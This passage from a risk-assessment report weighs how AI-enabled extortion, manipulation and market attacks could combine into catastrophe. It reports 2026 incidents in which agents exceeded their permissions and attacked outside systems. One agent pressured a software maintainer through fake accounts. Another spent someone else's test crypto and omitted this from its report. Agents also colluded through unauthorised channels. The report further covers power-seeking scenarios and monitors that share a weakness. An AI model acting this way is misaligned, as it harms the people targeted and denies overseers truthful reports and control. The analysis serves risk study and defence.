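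Limits on permissions don't require anyone to predict how a model will behave. Rescorla advises assuming that the model is as malicious as possible and then asking what damage it could do with the tools it has. An agent that can draft emails but needs approval to send them can't secretly threaten a customer. But a person then has to read the drafts, which removes part of the reason for using an agent.

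**Proof of personhood** would let people show that a distinct human holds each account, ideally without revealing who. Rescorla notes that most platforms don't really try to verify users' identities, and that digital IDs are uncommon. If a platform allowed one account per person and renting an account cost $20 a month, the 300 fake residents in the road dispute would cost $6,000 a month. That might deter a local campaigner but not a government. The check also wouldn't stop an operation that hires real people, as the Russian one in Latin America did.

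**Agent identification** would link an agent's actions to its operator, who may otherwise remain anonymous, as the person behind the agent MJ Rathbun did even after coming forward. **Operator liability** would make the operator pay for harm the agent causes. Both measures suit markets best because brokers already know who holds each account. Liability could also apply without proof of what a trading agent intended. But a firm may choose not to report a problem if reporting it wouldn't reduce the penalty.

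**Support for victims** can reduce the harm even when the attacker makes no mistakes. A teenager who can tell an adult about a threat without being blamed is less likely to pay or send more pictures. Giving victims accurate information may also reduce the attacker's income, as Coveware's explanation for the falling payment rate suggests.

**Safeguards in models** are weakest against a determined criminal, who can lie about the purpose of a task, as the operators in several extortion cases did, or switch to an open model and train away its refusals. Writing a threatening email doesn't require the best model, so safeguards probably do less against simple extortion than against attacks like those on PHP.

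### A ranking for one organisation

An invented brokerage with 200 employees stores clients' financial records and uses one AI agent for email and another for trading. Each year it has a 20% chance of a break-in followed by extortion, which would cost it $1 million, so its expected loss is $200,000 a year. If Rapid7's percentages apply, accounts without a second login check are responsible for $88,000 of this and software flaws for $50,000. All the other figures in the table are invented.

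| Repair | Cost per year | Expected loss it addresses | Share prevented | Loss prevented | Prevented per $1 spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the trading agent's orders | $2,000 | $40,000 | 50% | $20,000 | $10.00 |
| Second login check on every account | $10,000 | $88,000 | 80% | $70,400 | $7.04 |
| Deleting old client records | $15,000 | $200,000 | 30% | $60,000 | $4.00 |
| Patching internet-facing systems within a day | $8,000 | $50,000 | 50% | $25,000 | $3.13 |
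| Approval before the email agent writes to outsiders | $10,000 | $30,000 | 80% | $24,000 | $2.40 |
| Searching social media for fake accounts that spread rumours about the firm | $25,000 | $30,000 | 20% | $6,000 | $0.24 |

The firm should start with the order cap and the login check, then re-rank the remaining repairs, because some of them overlap. The login check reduces the expected loss from break-ins to $129,600, so deleting old records then prevents only about $38,900, or $2.59 per dollar spent. Fast patching now comes third. Once that is done, deletion prevents about $31,400, or $2.09 per dollar, and ranks behind approval for the email agent. All of these repairs are still worth doing. The search for fake accounts costs more than it saves the firm, and a platform could do it far more cheaply for everyone.

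Now suppose AI doubles the expected loss from software flaws to $100,000. Patching then prevents $50,000 of that loss, or $6.25 for each dollar spent, but still ranks below the login check. The firm therefore doesn't need a precise forecast of AI's abilities to choose its first two repairs.

The ranking depends more on whose losses the firm counts. If the firm also counts $1 million of harm to clients from each break-in, the login check, patching and deletion all become twice as valuable. Deleting old records then prevents about $4.18 of losses per dollar spent, even after the first three repairs, and moves ahead of approval for the email agent.

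## Judging whether the harms could combine into a catastrophe

Nearly all the damage described so far was local or brief, whereas an existential catastrophe would destroy humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a permanent dictatorship. People who think extortion, manipulation and market attacks could contribute to one make three main arguments. A single AI might use these methods to gain power, the harms might make one another worse without anyone planning it, or many AI systems might fail together because they share a flaw.

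### An AI that uses the harms to gain power

This argument has four premises:

1. An AI pursues a goal that people would stop if they understood it.
2. Money, helpers and distracted opponents would improve its chances.
3. Extortion can bring money and insiders, manipulation can bring allies, and disruption can provide cover.
4. Nobody stops the AI before it is powerful enough to resist.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside suggest that an AI outside human control could steal cryptocurrency, hire people to guard its hardware, play factions off against one another and sow discord in hostile countries. Power wouldn't have to be its ultimate goal, because power helps with almost any goal. Even an AI built only to fetch coffee would fail if someone switched it off first, so it would have a reason to prevent that.

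In one well-known scenario, a user tells an AI to collect every fact it can find about physics and leaves it running for weeks. The AI's habit of searching comes to outweigh its safety training. It breaks into data centres to run more copies of itself, and into cameras and message servers for more information. Once it realises that people will try to stop it, it disrupts power grids and uses mass manipulation to gain allies. In a companion scenario, competing companies make their business AIs steadily more ruthless, until one AI sets out to eliminate every rival.

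Both scenarios assume superhuman hacking and persuasion. Their details make them vivid but less likely, because every detail has to come true. Engineers consulted about the physics scenario thought a large model would run about a thousand times less efficiently on hijacked home computers than on specialised hardware.

### Harms that make one another worse

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Bales (2025) argues that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these will do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the total could be an existential catastrophe. His argument does not depend on AI seeking power.

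The claim about interaction is the crucial one. Bales argues that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the others, in four ways:

- Unemployment and inequality lead to unrest, which weakens the state.
- One emergency uses up the people and money needed for the next, as Covid did in British hospitals.
- Rich people can protect themselves, so they have less reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

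Extortion, manipulation and market attacks would contribute to a catastrophe mainly by creating emergencies and spreading disinformation. A wave of ransomware could occupy the security experts that a clearing house needs, while false reports delay the public response. Unrest and inaction by the rich depend more on how AI affects jobs and wealth. These three harms alone therefore make a weaker case for a combined catastrophe than Bales's full list, which also includes surveillance and biological weapons.

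How bad this gets depends on how strongly one round of harm feeds the next. Suppose a wave of attacks does $100 million in damage, and the weakened response then allows further damage equal to a fraction f of the previous round, again and again. For f below 1,

total damage = $100 million / (1 − f)

The total is $125 million if f is 0.2 and $1 billion if f is 0.9. If f is 1 or more, the damage keeps growing until something else stops it. Nobody has measured f for harms from AI. It may often be low, because people fix the weaknesses that an attack reveals. Bales accepts that a dramatic accident could lead to regulation that reduces other harms, but he deliberately focuses on cases that go badly. He claims only that the danger is plausible enough to investigate.

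Bales describes three ways such a crisis could become permanent. A few people, companies or states might gain lasting control. People might hand over so many decisions to competing AI systems that they can't take them back. Or an AI might seize power from a society too weak to resist, which would take less skill than defeating a healthy one. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly warns that society could drift into a "state of vulnerability" to loss of control.

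In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this kind of gradual build-up accumulative risk and distinguishes it from decisive risk, which comes from one abrupt event. An assessor who looks only for a single attack would miss the build-up.

### Many agents with one flaw

The third argument is that many agents could fail at once because they run on the same few models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have 80% of the market. A flaw in one company's model could quickly reach every application built on it. If something triggers the flaw everywhere at once, the failures might overwhelm defences designed for one failure at a time.

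Buying models from several developers may not solve this. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They measured how far each model's trades departed from what the gap between price and true value would predict. The more capable two models were, the more closely their departures matched. Whether they came from the same developer made no significant difference. This trend rests on 21 pairs from only seven models, so it needs testing on more models.

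For N models, the variance (a measure of spread) of the average departure is

variance = (1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

where σ² is the variance for one model and ρ is the average correlation between models. Adding models shrinks only the first term. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. Averaging over a hundred such models would therefore only halve the variance, whereas with independent models it would fall a hundredfold.

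Ross and colleagues also ran a simulated market. With accurate information, AI traders kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did. The researchers then showed every AI trader comments claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. When AIs did all the trading, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. Manipulation alone caused this market failure. But the comments all agreed and told the traders to use the lower value, and the market had no well-informed people who could profit from the mistake.

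People may be better at avoiding this kind of herding. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that language models make more similar choices than people do, and that people are much better at choosing differently from one another when they are rewarded for it.

### Which steps have already happened

Several incidents in 2026 provide evidence about the power-seeking argument. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs an agent took unapproved action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a free software project and used invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A student, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer, and the agent tried to discredit him from another false account, according to SC Media's *Student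 thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The maintainer refused the code.

Agents have also tried to get money. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an account. It tried and failed to get money for one, then found a free way to register. In June an OpenAI research model spent worthless test cryptocurrency from someone else's wallet. The model left this out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it three months later, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*.

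Agents can also work together against their instructions. OpenAI reported that its models communicated through unauthorised channels during tests that led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some agents collaborated and tampered with OpenAI's own systems, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026).

These incidents are weaker evidence that an AI would pursue power over the long term. IST concluded that the agents were trying to complete their immediate task, not to reach a broader goal. In every incident it examined, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents could reach the internet.

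An agent might not need to coerce anyone, because it can pay people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for physical tasks. One agent advertised for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi in Barcelona. Krook worries that people hired this way could carry out parts of a crime without knowing it.

| Step | Status | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
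| Agents attack outside systems without permission, sometimes together | Observed, during tests that reached real systems | The Hugging Face break-in |
| An agent takes money for its own use | Shown only in a test | Worthless test coins |
| An agent coerces a person into helping | Attempted on a real person, without success | Fake accounts that pressured a maintainer |
| An agent hires people for a crime | Conjecture | Only harmless errands |
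| Similar models mislead a whole market together | Shown only in simulation | Ross and colleagues' experiment |
| An agent disrupts a market to hide something else | Conjecture | None |
| Harms from AI reinforce one another until society can't respond | Conjecture | Comparisons with Covid and past unrest |
| Any of this leads to permanent loss of control | Conjecture | None |

### Objections and replies

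Coerced people are unreliable helpers, because they can refuse, change sides or call the police. If an AI needs 20 accomplices and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that all of them stay silent is 12%. AI systems can resist threats too. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) tested whether one agent could threaten another into approving something. When a threatened target refused, it usually named the coercion and said the threat had no bearing on its decision.

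An AI might need only one insider, though, and people who have paid to protect a secret have a reason to stay silent. A smear might also influence other AI systems even if its target ignores it. Scott Shambaugh, the programmer whom the agent MJ Rathbun attacked in a post, imagined an employer's AI finding it and rejecting him as prejudiced, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*.

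Market disruption and influence both tend to be short-lived. Prices recovered quickly from the flash crash and from false headlines, and the persuasive effect of a conversation with an AI mostly faded within months. But an attacker who wants cover may need only ten minutes of disruption, and one who wants a particular vote or approval needs influence only until that decision. Markets also had working clearing houses and trusted sources to correct false news when they recovered, and a combined attack might disable these. These points make a serious one-off attack more plausible, but they don't show how an AI would keep its allies for years.

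Each extra step also gives people another chance to notice. If each of ten steps has a 20% chance of discovery, the chance of getting through all ten unnoticed is about 11%. But people may notice a problem and still not stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team had seen agents using an improvised message board and going online without permission, but on-call staff a month later decided that an evaluation didn't need to stop. Agents can also act faster than people investigate. IST reports about 17,600 actions in four and a half days at Hugging Face, or more than 160 an hour.

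### A chain of probabilities

An invented example shows how much the answer depends on whether the steps are independent. Suppose an AI has to complete five steps, with the average chances in the second column of the table. The chance of each step assumes that the earlier ones have succeeded. If nothing else connects the steps, the chance of completing all five is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

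Now suppose the defences share a weakness in one case out of ten. For example, the company's email filter, its fraud checks and the program that monitors its agents might all use the same model, which the attacker knows how to fool. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns of this in software development, where a model tends to miss the same flaws it tends to create.

| Step | Average chance | With the shared weakness | Without it |
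|---|---|---|---|
| Get money and accounts | 50% | 90% | 46% |
| Get help from people | 20% | 60% | 16% |
| Break into a critical system | 10% | 50% | 5.6% |
| Do damage that backups and halts don't contain | 10% | 50% | 5.6% |
| Turn the damage into a catastrophe | 1% | 5% | 0.56% |

The average chance of each step is unchanged, but the overall chance rises to about 1 in 1,500, nearly 70 times as high. Multiplying the averages misses the cases where every defence fails together. Dependence can also lower the overall chance. If the first step alerts defenders and halves the chance of each of the other four, the overall chance falls to 1 in 1.6 million.

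An attacker may also try many times. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The right-hand column of the next table instead assumes that the shared weakness is present either for every attempt or for none.

| Attempts | All steps and attempts independent | One-in-ten chance of a lasting shared weakness |
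|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.07% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 11% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 20% |

The shared weakness matters most for the first few thousand attempts. After 100,000 attempts, the independent case is worse, because in the shared-weakness case there is a 90% chance that the weakness is absent and most attackers keep failing.

Both columns assume that defenders learn nothing from failed attempts, which is too pessimistic if defenders notice the failures. The chain also leaves out shortcuts. An AI that didn't need human helpers could skip the second step, which would make success five times as likely in the simple case. The last figure is the least certain, because nobody has seen damage of this kind become a catastrophe. If it were 0.01% instead of 1%, the answer in the simple case would be a hundred times smaller.

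### Early signs

IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, when people can no longer correct the AI and harm is widespread. IST put the 2026 incidents at Level 2, which covers isolated cases outside the laboratory. That rating is debatable because the criteria for Level 4 include three or more warning behaviours appearing together in one case, and IST found three in the case of the fake accounts: deception, manipulation and taking resources without permission. Level 2 is right only if Level 4 also requires its other criteria to be met, such as widespread incidents and measurable harm.

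Outsiders can watch for some signs without access to a company's records. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) recommend looking for agents that do far more than a task requires or use the skills of a state hacker for a trivial purpose. They also recommend collecting conversations in which users report deceptive behaviour. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) use this approach in *Scheming in the wild* to find real incidents. The number of incidents found may rise only because more people use agents, so an assessor should compare it with the amount of use. Bollinger and colleagues had no confirmed loss-of-control incident to check their methods against.

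The most informative signs would be steps that are still conjecture or have so far failed:

- **Power-seeking:** An agent pays for its own computing with stolen money, a person gives in to an agent's threat, or one agent combines extortion with manipulation.
- **Interacting harms:** Recovery takes longer after each incident, or one emergency repeatedly delays the response to another. Bollinger and colleagues add that people review an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful, so approvals that nobody reads are also a warning.
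- **Shared flaws:** Unrelated organisations fail on the same day because of the same model, or a company uses one model both to do a job and to check it.
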